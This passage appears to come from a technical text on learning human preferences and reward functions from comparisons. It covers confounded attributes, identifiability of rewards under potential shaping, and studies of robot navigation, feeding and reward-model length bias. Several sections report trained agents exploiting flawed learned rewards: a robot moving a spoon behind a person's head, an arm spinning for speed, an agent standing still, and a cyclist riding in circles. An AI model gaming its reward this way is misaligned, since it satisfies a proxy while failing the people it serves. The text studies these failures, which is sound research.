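Wilde and colleagues tried the method on 31 people who had first specified how they wanted a robot to behave. The robot carried materials between areas such as the loading docks and an assembly line in a simulated factory, based on the layout of a real one. Each participant drew between 10 and 38 traffic rules on a map, where they could mark one-way and two-way roads, areas to avoid and zones with a speed limit.

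The system first assumed that users wanted every rule obeyed. In each of up to 20 rounds, it showed the user two paths for the same trip, the best one so far and an alternative, and asked which was better. If the user chose the alternative, it became the new best path for that trip. The rounds covered various pairs of start and goal, and the system chose trips on which the alternative could save a lot of time. An answer about one trip could also rule out weights that mattered for another, as in the example with the school gate.

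Users wanted the robot to follow roads, so Wilde and colleagues gave each road a negative weight, which lowered the cost of a path when the robot drove along the road in the right direction. The weight of a rule against something, such as entering a certain area, was the time the robot would have to save to justify breaking the rule once.

Thirty of the 31 participants accepted at least one alternative, and on average participants did so in 44% of the rounds. On 62% of the trips they saw, they at some point rejected the path that followed their original rules. People who had drawn more rules were more likely to accept alternatives. So most of these users had written, as rules, preferences they would trade for time. The planners' distinction between strict and soft constraints shows up clearly when breaking a rule saves time, which is why choices between routes with equal arrival times could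 not reveal it.

The robot also got faster. Wilde and colleagues divided the average duration of the paths under a user's rules by the duration without rules. For the trips in the study, this ratio fell from 1.81 to 1.55, so the revision removed about a third of the extra time that the rules had added. The ratio also varied less between users, with its standard deviation falling from 0.43 to 0.22. The time saved is probably a cautious estimate, because the system used high weights where the answers left a range of possible ones. A rule that never came up in a comparison stayed as strict as it had been at the start.

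This is good evidence that people will trade their own rules against time, but weaker evidence that the system learned how much time each rule was worth to them. The system began with the strictest possible reading of the rules, so almost any alternative a user accepted would make the robot faster. Wilde and colleagues report how often users accepted alternatives and how much time this saved, but not how well the learned weights predicted new choices. The revised rules also left the robot more freedom, which made its movements less predictable. Users might well care about that, but the formula for scoring routes had no term for it.

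For 4 of the 31 participants, no set of weights fit all their answers. They may have made mistakes, or the number of minutes they would spend to avoid breaking a rule may have depended on the trip, as it does for a user with a deadline. The other 27 did not necessarily fit the model. On each trip the system stops asking once all the remaining weights lead to the same path, so contradictions could only appear between different trips, and with at most 20 answers many would have gone undetected.

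The interface also made the learner's task much easier than usual. It displayed the duration of both paths, listed the rules each path broke and highlighted them on the map, so users didn't have to notice that a path ran through a busy area or guess how much longer the detour would take. Users had also drawn the attributes that mattered, so the learner only had to estimate how much time each was worth to them.

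Even then, the answers were sometimes hard to interpret. Some participants said they had rejected a path because it broke both a minor rule and a major one, and would have accepted it if it had broken only the minor one. The system had no way to detect this. Others were frustrated at having to choose between two bad paths, and almost half wanted to go back and change their rules.

### Newer studies of route preferences

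Researchers have since tried other ways to learn how people weigh speed against safety when choosing routes. *PATH* (2026), a system for driving remote-controlled vehicles off-road, learns from how people drive and has a setting that adjusts the balance between difficult terrain and speed. A later section covers what observed driving can reveal.

In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), 24 participants looked at images and described in words how they would like a robot to behave, in terms of route length, speed and distance from people and obstacles. Language models turned these descriptions into rules for different situations and then into numerical weights. People can quickly describe an exception, such as keeping further away from people only when a corridor is busy, that would take many comparisons to uncover. But a phrase like "keep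 well away" doesn't specify how much longer or slower a route the person would accept for the extra distance, so the program has to supply that trade-off. The participants rated the rules and the explanations of the weights, and the robot did not act on the weights during that part of the study. High ratings would therefore not show that the weights match the choices people would make between actual routes.

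The study by Tung and colleagues is closest to the delivery example. Their robot brings food to a customer through a street network taken from a real map, and each route is described by its length and how much of it runs over grass, asphalt, concrete and paving. To choose its questions, the system simulates several users who weight these attributes differently, finds the best route for each, and shows the person the pair of routes expected to be most informative. It can also change the surfaces on the map to create trade-offs that the real streets do not offer.

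Each of the 25 participants answered six questions per task with each method. The researchers assigned their preferences, telling them that the robot should avoid crossing asphalt roads and could drive on grass, though that might use more energy. This gave the researchers true weights to compare with the learned ones. The two sets had a median correlation of 0.78 for the delivery task, against 0.57 and 0.38 for two other ways of choosing questions. On a second task, in which a robot arm had to keep a cup of coffee away from electronics, the median was 0.97.

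A learner's scores can correlate highly with the true ones even if it hasn't learned the trade-off between safety and time. In the delivery task, the true weights were −5 for asphalt, −2 for grass, −1 for route length and −0.1 for each of the other surfaces. Suppose a learner gave asphalt a weight of −5 and ignored everything else. If all the attributes varied equally and independently, its scores would still have a correlation of 0.91 with the true ones. But because it ignored route length, it could not predict how long a detour the user would accept to avoid a stretch of asphalt, and it would send the robot on a detour of any length to avoid a single road.

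## What goes wrong when ends and means vary together in the plans shown?

A learner can end up ignoring route length, or crediting the wrong attribute altogether, because of the routes somebody chose to show the user. In a confounded comparison, the two plans differ in several attributes at once, so the choice doesn't reveal which one mattered. Most real comparisons are like this, and they do little harm if the attributes come apart in other comparisons. Sometimes they never do. (Some ambiguity would survive even if the user compared every possible pair, but here the trouble lies in which pairs the user sees.)

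### Two attributes that always appear together

Suppose every route through the pedestrian zone also uses a lane in the wrong direction. Avoiding one crossing is still worth w minutes to the user, and avoiding one stretch of wrong-way driving is worth v. If the user picks a 26-minute detour that does neither over a 20-minute route with one of each, but accepts the 20-minute route when the detour takes 28 minutes, then w + v lies between 6 and 8. Further questions can narrow the sum, say to 7, but they can't divide it. Now the city opens a properly marked lane through the zone, which creates a 23-minute route with one crossing and no wrong-way driving. What the robot should do depends on the division:

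| w | v | Adjusted time of the new route | Better than the 26-minute detour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 30 | No |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 26.5 | No |
| 0 | 7 | 23 | Yes |

Most learners will still give a single answer. If the learner penalises the squares of the weights, as many do to avoid extreme values, it will set both weights to 3.5, because that gives the smallest penalty for a sum of 7. The robot then takes the detour by a margin of half a minute, which comes entirely from the penalty.

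Both of these attributes concern manner, but the same algebra applies when one attribute is an end and the other is a means. Suppose every route through the zone ends at the front door and every other route ends at the back. A user who keeps choosing the detour may want the parcel at the back door or may want the robot to keep away from pedestrians. The fixed-result test would show which, but it needs two routes to the same door, one through the zone and one around it, and this set has no such pair.

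### When the safer route is also the faster one

Dominated routes cause a different problem. Suppose the user prefers a 19-minute route with no crossings to a 24-minute route with one. Every non-negative w fits that choice, so a learner that keeps an interval for w will leave it unchanged. A learner that fits two free weights may instead settle on a specific w that the choice doesn't support. Suppose it subtracts a from a route's return for each minute and b for each crossing, so that w = b/a. The gap between the two returns is 5a + b, and the fit improves as the gap grows. If all the comparisons are like this one and the learner penalises a² + b², it will settle on weights in the ratio 5 to 1, which makes avoiding a crossing worth 12 seconds. If the programmer had measured time in hours, the same choices and the same penalty would have made it worth 12 hours. Rescaling the attributes to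 similar ranges, a common precaution, makes such answers look more plausible, but the choices still don't determine w.

After training on a thousand pairs of this kind, the learner would also score perfectly on a thousand more, whatever positive value of w it had learned.

### Weights and directions

Both cases follow from a general rule. Write θ for the list of weights and Δ for the list of differences between two plans, attribute by attribute. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of a choice depends only on θ · Δ, the weighted sum of the differences. Suppose there is a list u for which u · Δ = 0 in every pair the user sees. Then for any number c,

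(θ + cu) · Δ = θ · Δ,

and the learner can't distinguish θ from θ + cu. Weights are therefore recoverable only along directions in which the compared plans differ. With the attributes in the order minutes, crossings and wrong-way stretches, every Δ in the first example has the form (t, k, k), and u is (0, 1, −1). Raising the weight on crossings and lowering the weight on wrong-way driving by the same amount changes no prediction.

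Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a version with error bars. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the return is a weighted sum of known attributes, the error in the fitted weights shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of weights and n the number of comparisons. The result covers comparisons of complete plans. But the error it bounds is a special one, whose square is

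the average over the pairs shown of ((θ̂ − θ) · Δ)²,

where θ̂ is the fitted list. This is the average squared mistake in the predicted gap between two plans. A mistake along u adds nothing to it. So the theorem promises good predictions on pairs like those the learner has seen, and makes no promise about w and v separately.

The distinction matters once a robot acts on the weights. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with only four options in which a system that acts on the best-fitting weights falls short of the best option by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has. A pessimistic system does better by keeping all the weights that fit the answers reasonably well and judging each option by its worst case under them. In the example with w + v = 7, the worst case for the new lane is 30 minutes, so the robot takes the 26-minute detour. This protects a user who hates crossings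 but adds three minutes for a user who minded only the wrong-way driving, and the robot still can't tell which user it is serving.

Attributes are seldom perfectly correlated, so enough answers can separate them. In ordinary linear regression, if the differences in two attributes have correlation ρ, the variance of each estimated weight grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²). The factor is 1.6 for a correlation of 0.6, 5.3 for 0.9 and 50 for 0.99. The exact figures differ when a learner fits choices, but the pattern is much the same. At a correlation of 0.99, separating the attributes may take about fifty times as many answers as it would if they were uncorrelated.

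### Cupboards, snacks and dishes

Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints*, describe a case that mixes an end with a means as a robot prepares a table. In one plan, the robot closes the cupboards and puts out the snacks before the dishes. In the other, it leaves the cupboards open and puts out the dishes first. The user picks the first plan, but may have chosen it for the closed cupboards, which are part of the result, for the serving order, which is part of the manner, or for both.

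Narcomey and colleagues call this ambiguity "unavoidable". To learn a user's preferences from a reasonable number of questions, they argue, each question has to involve several preferences at once. That seems right about the single choice, but a second choice can clear it up. Swap the orders, so that the user compares closed cupboards and dishes first with open cupboards and snacks first:

| What the user cares about | First choice | Second choice |
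|---|---|---|
| Closed cupboards only | Closed, snacks first | Closed, dishes first |
| Snacks first only | Closed, snacks first | Open, snacks first |
| Both equally | Closed, snacks first | No preference |

Using both comparisons makes it possible to separate the two features, even though each comparison confounds them on its own. If the user may favor, oppose or be indifferent to each feature, and the features matter equally whenever both matter, each of the nine possible combinations of attitudes produces a different pair of answers.

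Mixing preferences doesn't always save questions, either. Here, one question about the cupboards alone and one about the order alone would have worked just as well. A choice between two plans gives at most one bit of information, so thirty independent yes-or-no preferences, each equally likely to go either way, require at least thirty choices on average, however the tester arranges them. Mixing helps when few attributes matter. If exactly one of 32 matters, a tester can give one plan the better version of 16 attributes and the other plan the better version of the rest, then keep halving the group that contains the one that matters. This finds it in five questions, while testing one attribute at a time could take 31. Each answer is ambiguous when the user gives it, but the five together identify the attribute.

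A harder problem is that some attributes are physically linked. Narcomey and colleagues included preferences about the final state of the cupboards, the order of tasks, and how many cupboards and drawers the robot operates. If a cupboard starts out open, closing it counts as an operation. To compare a plan that closes it with one that leaves it open, at an equal number of operations, the tester would have to make the robot needlessly operate a drawer in the plan that leaves it open, and a user might well object to that.

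The simulations suggest that ambiguity was a fairly small problem. Each simulated user had three preferences and answered ten questions. When users made no errors, a baseline that picked at random among the sets of preferences consistent with all ten answers got all three preferences right 90% of the time. The researchers' neural networks did so 68% to 72% of the time, so most of their errors came from the networks rather than from ambiguity in the answers.

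Noise lowered the results far more. With slightly unreliable users, the baseline fell to 53% and the best network reached 65%. At a noise level that Narcomey and colleagues describe as typical, the baseline reached 7% and the network 22%. The baseline treats every answer as certain, so a single wrong answer makes it rule out the user's true preferences. If errors were independent, its results at the lowest noise level imply that only about one answer in twenty was wrong. Real users might err more or less often and, unlike the simulated users, would not weigh all three preferences equally.

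### Accurate predictions and useless robots

In these simulations, the learner had a list of the preferences a user might have. A neural network that takes raw measurements as input must instead learn which ones matter. Tien and colleagues made the first systematic study of how this goes wrong when the network learns from comparisons. They used simulated tasks with a known "true" reward. In the three main tasks, a jointed arm reaches for a target, a robot feeds a person with a spoon, and a robot scratches an itch on a person's arm.

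For each task, the researchers trained a robot on the true reward, then replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. This produced complete plans of very different quality. They formed all 52,326 possible pairs from 324 plans and used the true reward to choose the better plan in each pair, so the comparisons contained no human error. They fitted a neural network to these choices and tested it on pairs from 60 further plans. Finally, they trained a new robot to maximise the learned reward.

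| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Success of a robot trained on it | Success of a robot trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The fault lay in the learned reward for feeding rather than in the second round of training, which found behaviour that scored well on that reward. The bad robot scored 277 points on the learned reward and the good one 124, but on the true reward they scored −27 and 129.

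In the feeding task, the learned reward favoured moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Let y be the distance in centimetres from the mouth to the spoon, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The true reward, ignoring its other terms, is −|y|, which is highest at the mouth. The learned reward behaved more like −y. Both formulas give −10 when the spoon is 10 cm in front of the mouth, but when it is 10 cm behind, the true reward is still −10 and the learned one is +10. Most of the recorded plans approached from the front, where the two formulas agree, so the training and test pairs did little to reveal the difference.

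The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin. Fast-moving states in the data were slightly more likely to be good, and the network gave speed a small positive weight. That weight hardly affects a choice between two ordinary plans, but the robot could reach speeds far beyond any in the data. At fifty times the usual speed, for example, speed would add five points instead of a tenth of a point.

Tien and colleagues call speed a distractor, a measurement given to the network that has no effect on the true reward. The more distractors they removed from the reaching task, the better the robot did. Removing them did not help with feeding, because the position of the spoon does affect the true reward and the network had learned that effect incorrectly.

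More data helped in some tasks. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate at feeding from 6% to 60%, but at reaching only from 4% to 10%. Success at scratching stayed near zero. In a running task whose reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the larger data sets produced a roughly correct learned reward. So confusion is not inevitable, and it seems less of a danger when one visible attribute accounts for nearly all the value.

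Two natural remedies failed. Penalising the robot for straying from the kind of behaviour in the data made its behaviour worse, because the robot found ways to exploit the penalty too. Adding comparisons of the robot's own latest plans over fifty rounds did not help either, as the behaviour was still poor even though test accuracy was high. This second failure is surprising because Christiano and colleagues had good results on other tasks when they collected comparisons during training.

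### A means mistaken for the end

Only some of these failures confuse ends with means. The spoon behind the head is a mistake about the end alone, since the network used the right feature of the result but got its shape wrong. The spinning arm is closer to a confusion of the two, because the network assigned credit to a feature of the manner for results that only tended to accompany it.

The clearest case is a variant of the feeding task in which Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward network. The simulated preferences still depended on whether food reached the mouth, but the network could observe only the means of getting it there, such as the spoon and the robot's movements. It learned to reward bringing the spoon to the mouth. The robot did this but spilled the food on the way, and succeeded only 4% of the time. When the network could observe the food, the robot succeeded 97%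 of the time. That is well above the 60% in the main experiment, so the details of training evidently matter a great deal. Only the reward network needed to observe the food, since a robot trained on the true reward fed the person 99% of the time without observing it.

In the scratching task, the network's inputs measured the end only in parts. A scratch required contact at the right place, some movement since the last contact and not too much force. The network received all of these measurements but did not learn to combine them, even with more data and a larger network. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added a single feature that recorded whether a scratch had taken place. A designer who can name and measure the end may therefore avoid a lot of confusion, but this helps little when the learner is supposed to discover the user's ends.

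No human judged any plan in these experiments. The true rewards did include how the robot did the task, such as how hard it pressed on the person, but the researchers did not check whether the learned reward weighed that force correctly against spilled food or missed scratches. A success rate can't show this, because a robot could feed everyone perfectly and still have learned the wrong weight for force.

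### Calm water and large red boxes

Later experiments in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) create this confusion on purpose. "Offline" means that the plans come from a fixed collection recorded in advance. In three of the six tasks, a simulated agent crosses a grid while holding a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. In plans that go straight to the goal and stop there, still water coincides with success. A learner that rewards still water will get those comparisons right, but the agent can then collect the reward by standing still anywhere.

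On a version of the grid with lava, the standard method earned an average return of 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8 across five runs. Chen and colleagues report that the methods differed mainly in how often a run learned the wrong goal entirely. Which runs did so seems to have been random, as one would expect if the comparisons were consistent with both goals.

Their own method looks for the plan whose rank would reveal most about the reward and sorts it into a single ranked list, which compares it with every other plan on the list. It averaged 17.7 on the lava task, with a standard deviation of 2.0, and had the highest average on five of the six tasks. The statistical evidence is modest, and the method may be sensitive to noise, since one misplaced plan creates many false comparisons. Even a perfect ranking can't separate preferences about the water from preferences about the goal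 if no recorded plan stops anywhere except at the goal.

The most direct recent replication is *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026). A simulated robot arm has to handle the larger of two cubes. During training for each task, the larger cube is always the same colour, and the researchers then swap the colours. An ordinary learner that worked from camera images predicted 83% of choices correctly in the picking task before the swap and 17% after it. In a pulling task, its accuracy fell from 100% to 5%. Guessing would give 50%, so the learner must have been following the colour.

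One remedy is to attach a reason to each choice, such as "the cube is larger". The method turns this reason into a direction in the learner's internal description of plans. A stricter version requires the difference in score between two plans to come from that direction, and the rest of the score to be about equal for both. After training on four tasks together, this version was right at least 96% of the time when the colours were swapped.

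Some of that improvement came from the data. The larger cube was red in two of the tasks and blue in the other two, so color did not consistently go with size across the four. An ordinary learner also improved when trained on all four, from 17% to 53% on picking and from 5% to 59% on pulling. The rest of the improvement came from the reasons, and few were needed. In an easier version without camera images, giving reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons brought accuracy on picking to 78%, compared with 54% for an ordinary learner without reasons.

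A program wrote all the reasons, and they were always correct, but people may leave out part of their reason or give one that sounds better than the real one. A true reason can also leave out the purpose. In Hwang and colleagues' motivating example, a person wants a box big enough to store toys. The learner can infer from "The box is larger" that size matters and colour doesn't, but not that a smaller box would do if the toys fitted.

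### Long answers and good answers

When the plan is a language model's written answer, the end is roughly the information it gives the reader, and the manner is roughly its length, tone and layout. The two tend to vary together, since a fuller answer is usually longer.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, measured how much such links matter. They took answers already scored for truthfulness and instruction following, and generated choices from a formula that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction following at three quarters. They then varied the correlation between the two scores in the training data and tested the learned rewards on new pairs, some with the same correlation as the training data and some with a negative one.

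| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy when the correlation is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

At a correlation of 0.6, the learner had lost about a third of its advantage over guessing on the unfamiliar pairs, though the figures in the middle column would give a developer little reason to worry. The correlation in the data set as a whole is 0.63. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that more data could in principle solve this problem, because the attributes don't always vary together. If they were perfectly correlated, no amount of such data could solve it.

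They also describe confounding that comes from the raters. Someone testing whether a chatbot is helpful asks it for help, while someone testing whether it is harmless tries to provoke it. When the type of request always matched the rater's objective in training, none of their models predicted more than 55% of choices correctly for mismatched pairs, such as a rater interested in helpfulness judging answers to a provocation. The delivery robot would have the same difficulty if only impatient users ordered hot lunches.

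One way to detect confusion is to test reward models on pairs that break the usual link. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a benchmark of 1,000 pairs in which one answer is at least 30% longer and has at least as much formatting, but a person preferred the shorter one. A model that relies on length and formatting will do badly on it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) creates its own pairs, for example by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases, and compares the model's choices with people's. As a remedy, it adds training pairs in which the padded version loses. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) instead improves or degrades one quality of an answer at a time, at least in the idealised version that it analyses. Both remedies add differences in directions that the original data lacked.

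Comparisons of complete plans can separate what people want from how they want it done only for attributes that somebody has thought of. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds signs that some reward models give higher scores to the writing style of particular language models, which a benchmark about length would not reveal. This is perhaps because those language models wrote many of the answers in the training data. The effect accounts for about 1% of the variation in how the reward models rank answers on average, but 4% to 16% in individual cases.

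Correcting one attribute can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence in its answers, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty changed neither. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which adds words, and that reward models tend to score the resulting confidence highly. They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem to another attribute. To tell the two apart, a developer has to train a model on the corrected reward and measure what else has changed. They surveyed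 30 published remedies, and none was reported with enough measurements to rule out such a shift.

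## What stays ambiguous after every possible comparison?

In the experiments with the calm water and the coloured cubes, the problem came from the choice of which pairs to show. Suppose instead that the user compares every complete plan the environment allows with every other, any number of times, and that the learner uses the right preference model. Skalse and colleagues found that, roughly speaking, these comparisons would determine by how many points each plan beats every other, but not which steps the points come from.

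### Ten points at the door, or five at the bridge

Suppose the delivery robot earns 10 points for arriving at the customer's door and nothing along the way. One route crosses a bridge and then goes to the door. A different reward function gives 5 points for reaching the bridge and 5 for going from there to the door, so this route still earns 10. We still have to check whether the two functions give equal totals when the robot avoids the bridge, or when it drives onto the bridge and turns back.

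Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a recipe that keeps all the totals equal, now known as potential shaping. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Then change the reward R for a step from state s to state s′ into

R′ = R + Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the example, the bridge has a potential of 5, and every other place, including the depot and the door, has a potential of 0. Driving onto the bridge now earns 5 extra points and driving off it costs 5:

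| Route from the depot | Original points, step by step | New points, step by step | Total under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, door | 0, 10 | 5, 5 | 10 |
| Zone, door | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 10 |
| Bridge, zone, door | 0, 0, 10 | 5, −5, 10 | 10 |

(The table leaves out the costs of minutes and crossings, which stay as they were.)

The totals agree for any choice of potentials in between. If a plan passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the recipe adds

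(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)) = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the difference between the last and the first. Similarly, a hiker's climbs and descents add up to the difference in height between the start and end of the walk. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) develops this analogy and treats shaping as the gradient of the potential. Here the potential is zero at both ends, so shaping doesn't change any plan's total reward.

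With a discount factor γ, the recipe becomes R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which changes a plan's discounted total by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). Skalse and colleagues let plans run forever, so the first term goes to zero. For example, if γ is 0.99 per minute, a robot that parks permanently on the bridge gains 4.95 points when it arrives and then loses 0.05 every minute, and the discounted losses add up to exactly 4.95. Without discounting, a robot that broke down on the bridge would keep its 5 points, and a comparison with that plan could expose the difference between R and R′. So in the undiscounted case, the potential must be the same wherever a plan can end for the two rewards to remain indistinguishable.

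If a designer adds 5 points for reaching the bridge and takes nothing back when the robot leaves, the robot can collect points by moving on and off the bridge without delivering anything. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs to bonuses that do not come from a potential. In one case from 1998, a simulated cyclist earned points for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in circles.

### A preference for the bridge would show

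Comparisons of complete routes can reveal a real liking for the bridge. If the user enjoys the thought of the robot crossing the river and values that at 5 points, bridge routes total 15 and the others 10, and the user's choices will reflect the difference. Potential shaping can neither create nor remove this difference, because potentials cancel along every complete route. The comparisons therefore identify the user's net preference between routes, but not where the value lies within a route.

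The same goes for things the user dislikes. Suppose the robot loses 4 points whenever it enters the pedestrian zone. A potential of 4 inside the zone moves that loss to the moment when the robot leaves. If the states also count the crossings so far, a potential of 4 per crossing, dropping to 0 on arrival, postpones the entire loss until the parcel arrives. The reward function then looks as if the user cared only about the number of crossings on record at delivery. This is the redescription objection again, with two reward functions that predict the same choices. We can't tell whether something is an end or a means from where a learned reward function puts the points.

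The fixed-result test still works because it uses only totals. If the robot waits six minutes at the depot before taking route A, route B still leads by 8 points, however the points are distributed along route A.

The learner can freely choose one number, called a potential, for each state between the start and the end. In a city with 200 junctions besides the depot and the door, it can choose 200 potentials without changing any prediction about complete routes. The learners that estimated only a penalty per minute and a penalty per crossing lacked this freedom, because moving points to the bridge would have required a third weight. They put the crossing penalty at the crossing because the model's designer had specified it there. A neural network can represent many more functions, and the user's choices between complete plans do not determine which of the equivalent functions it learns.

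### Why nothing else stays hidden

Imagine a user who can state the exact return of every complete plan. Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions agree on all these returns only if they differ by potential shaping with a potential of 0 at the start. (They may also differ on steps that the robot can never reach, which is true of all the results on complete plans below.)

The proof builds the potential from the two functions. It starts with a state, such as the bridge, and one way of getting there. Each plan that starts this way has the same total under both functions, and the points earned before the bridge don't depend on what the robot does afterwards. So the two functions must differ by the same amount on every continuation from the bridge. In the example, the rest of the route earns 10 points under the original function and 5 under the new one, so the bridge's potential is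 the difference, 5. Repeating this for every state gives the whole potential, and subtracting the potentials of neighbouring states gives the change at each step.

Choices between complete plans provide almost as much information. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the user picks one plan over another with probability P, its return is higher by ln(P/(1 − P)). For example, if the user picks B over A 88% of the time, B's return is about 2 higher. Comparing every plan with one reference plan therefore gives every return relative to that plan. The only additional ambiguity is a constant added to every return, such as 30 points that the robot receives at the outset whatever it does. These comparisons can detect the bonus for leaving the depot, which earlier comparisons between routes could not, as long as staying in the depot is one of the plans compared.

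Skalse and colleagues go through several kinds of evidence in this way. If the user provides an unlimited amount of each, this is what stays open:

| Evidence | Still undetermined |
|---|---|
| Exact returns of complete plans | Place of value |
| Noisy choices between complete plans | Place of value, a constant |
| Noisy choices between segments | Nothing, for steps that can happen |
| Error-free choices between complete plans | Place of value, a constant, the scale, sometimes more |
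| Error-free choices between segments | The scale, and sometimes all but the order and signs of the step rewards |
| Choices between gambles over complete plans | Place of value, a constant, the scale |

Comparing segments can show where in a plan the value lies, because a segment can end at the bridge. The proof compares a single step with an empty segment, in which nothing happens. If driving onto the bridge is worth nothing, the user picks it half the time, and if it is worth 5 points, 99.3% of the time. But this assumes that people can judge such a comparison and that they count only the points inside the segment, not where it leads, which may not hold (see the next section). It also requires segments of different lengths. If every segment lasts two seconds, adding a point per second to the reward adds 2 points to both sides, which changes no choices but could turn a penalty for delay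 into a bonus.

The environment determines how much error-free choices between segments reveal. Skalse and colleagues construct one environment with a single state and two actions, worth 1 and 1 + γ. With γ at 0.9, taking the better action once is worth 1.9, the same as taking the other twice, and this tie fixes the ratio between them. In another of their environments, the robot earns a reward only on its first step. The user ranks the segments the same way whether that step is worth 1 point or 1,000.

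Skalse and colleagues show that error-free choices between complete plans leave open at least the place of value, the constant and the scale. A later theorem shows that nothing else stays open in an idealised case, where the discount factor is at least 0.5 and the user ranks every conceivable sequence of states and actions, even those the environment rules out. A ranking can reveal how much one ingredient is worth relative to another when the plans combine the same ingredients in many different amounts. For example, error-free choices between routes had already put the value of avoiding a crossing between 3 and 5 minutes, and more of them could have narrowed that range.

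Choices between gambles more directly reveal the relative sizes of the differences between returns. Suppose delivery to the door is worth 10 points, a parcel brought back to the depot is worth 0, and delivery to a locker is somewhere in between. If the user is indifferent between the locker for certain and a 70% chance of the door with a 30% chance of the depot, the locker is worth 7. The values 20, 14 and 0 would fit equally well, as would 110, 107 and 100. Such choices determine the returns up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that changing returns in this way is equivalent to rescaling the step rewards and applying potential shaping.

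### What hesitation reveals

Oddly, a user who makes mistakes tells the learner more than one who never does. A user who always picks the better plan reveals only which plan is better (ordinal information), not how much better it is (cardinal information). Under the Bradley-Terry model, a user picks the better plan 73% of the time when its score is 1 higher and 88% of the time when it is 2 higher, so the frequency of mistakes reveals the difference in score. A flawless user picks the better plan every time in both cases.

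Choice frequencies reveal how strongly a user prefers one plan to another only if the user's mistakes depend on the strength of that preference. If the user weighed the plans perfectly but pressed the wrong button one time in ten, every unequal pair would split 90 to 10, and the frequencies would reveal only the order of the plans. Skalse and colleagues point out that many kinds of noise don't reveal preference strength as the Bradley-Terry model does, and that their results assume the learner models the noise correctly.

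The earlier route comparisons show how much can depend on this. Route B takes six minutes longer than A but avoids two crossings, while C has one crossing more than D but saves five minutes. Write g for B's lead over A and h for C's lead over D, both calculated from the user's choice frequencies. If a minute costs m and a crossing costs c, then g = 2c − 6m and h = 5m − c, so avoiding a crossing is worth

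w = c/m = 5 − 4h/(g + 2h) minutes.

With g = 2 and h = 1, w is 4. If the map showed C and D less clearly, the user might pick C 62% of the time instead of 73%. The learner would treat the extra hesitation as a weaker preference, so h would fall to 0.5 and the estimate of w would rise to 4.33. But as long as the user picks B and C more than half the time, the estimate stays between 3 and 5. The order of the plans fixes that interval, and the noise model affects only where the estimate falls within it.

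Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study the case where a learner must also estimate the noise. Their model gives each answer from a language model an average score and bell-curve noise with its own spread. Doubling all the scores and all the noise changes no choice probability, so comparisons alone can't determine the scale. They prove that two yes-or-no questions about single answers are enough to determine it. Suppose the questions ask whether an answer is worth more than 0 points and more than 10, and the replies are "yes" 97.7% and 30.9% of the time. The lower threshold is then 2 standard deviations below the average and the upper one half a standard deviation above it. The 10 points between them span 2.5 standard deviations, so the noise has a standard deviation of 4 and the average score is 8. The thresholds also fix the zero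 point, which settles the constant. In their experiments on existing preference data, other reward models or language models supplied the yes-or-no replies.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that choice frequencies are a poor guide to importance. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling error to the same answer with one, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat the two preferences as equally strong. Unlimited data could in theory reveal a difference, but the method is least practical for the preferences that matter most, because users would almost never pick the worse plan. They would pick it about once in 22,000 choices if the better plan had a lead of 10, and about once in 485 million if the lead were 20.

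Whitfill and Slocum instead asked raters how much they would pay for the better of two answers. Five raters gave more than 25,000 such judgments in total, and reported that each took roughly 6% to 10% longer than simply choosing. A model trained on these amounts predicted further amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. This suggests that the choices had lost information about strength of preference, although the payments were hypothetical and the first model had the advantage of being tested on the kind of number it was trained on.

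Some methods do not rely on hesitation. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the Bradley-Terry model but also describes an alternative that treats choices as error-free and finds rewards by linear programming, with constraints much like the inequalities for w.

### When the ambiguity does no harm

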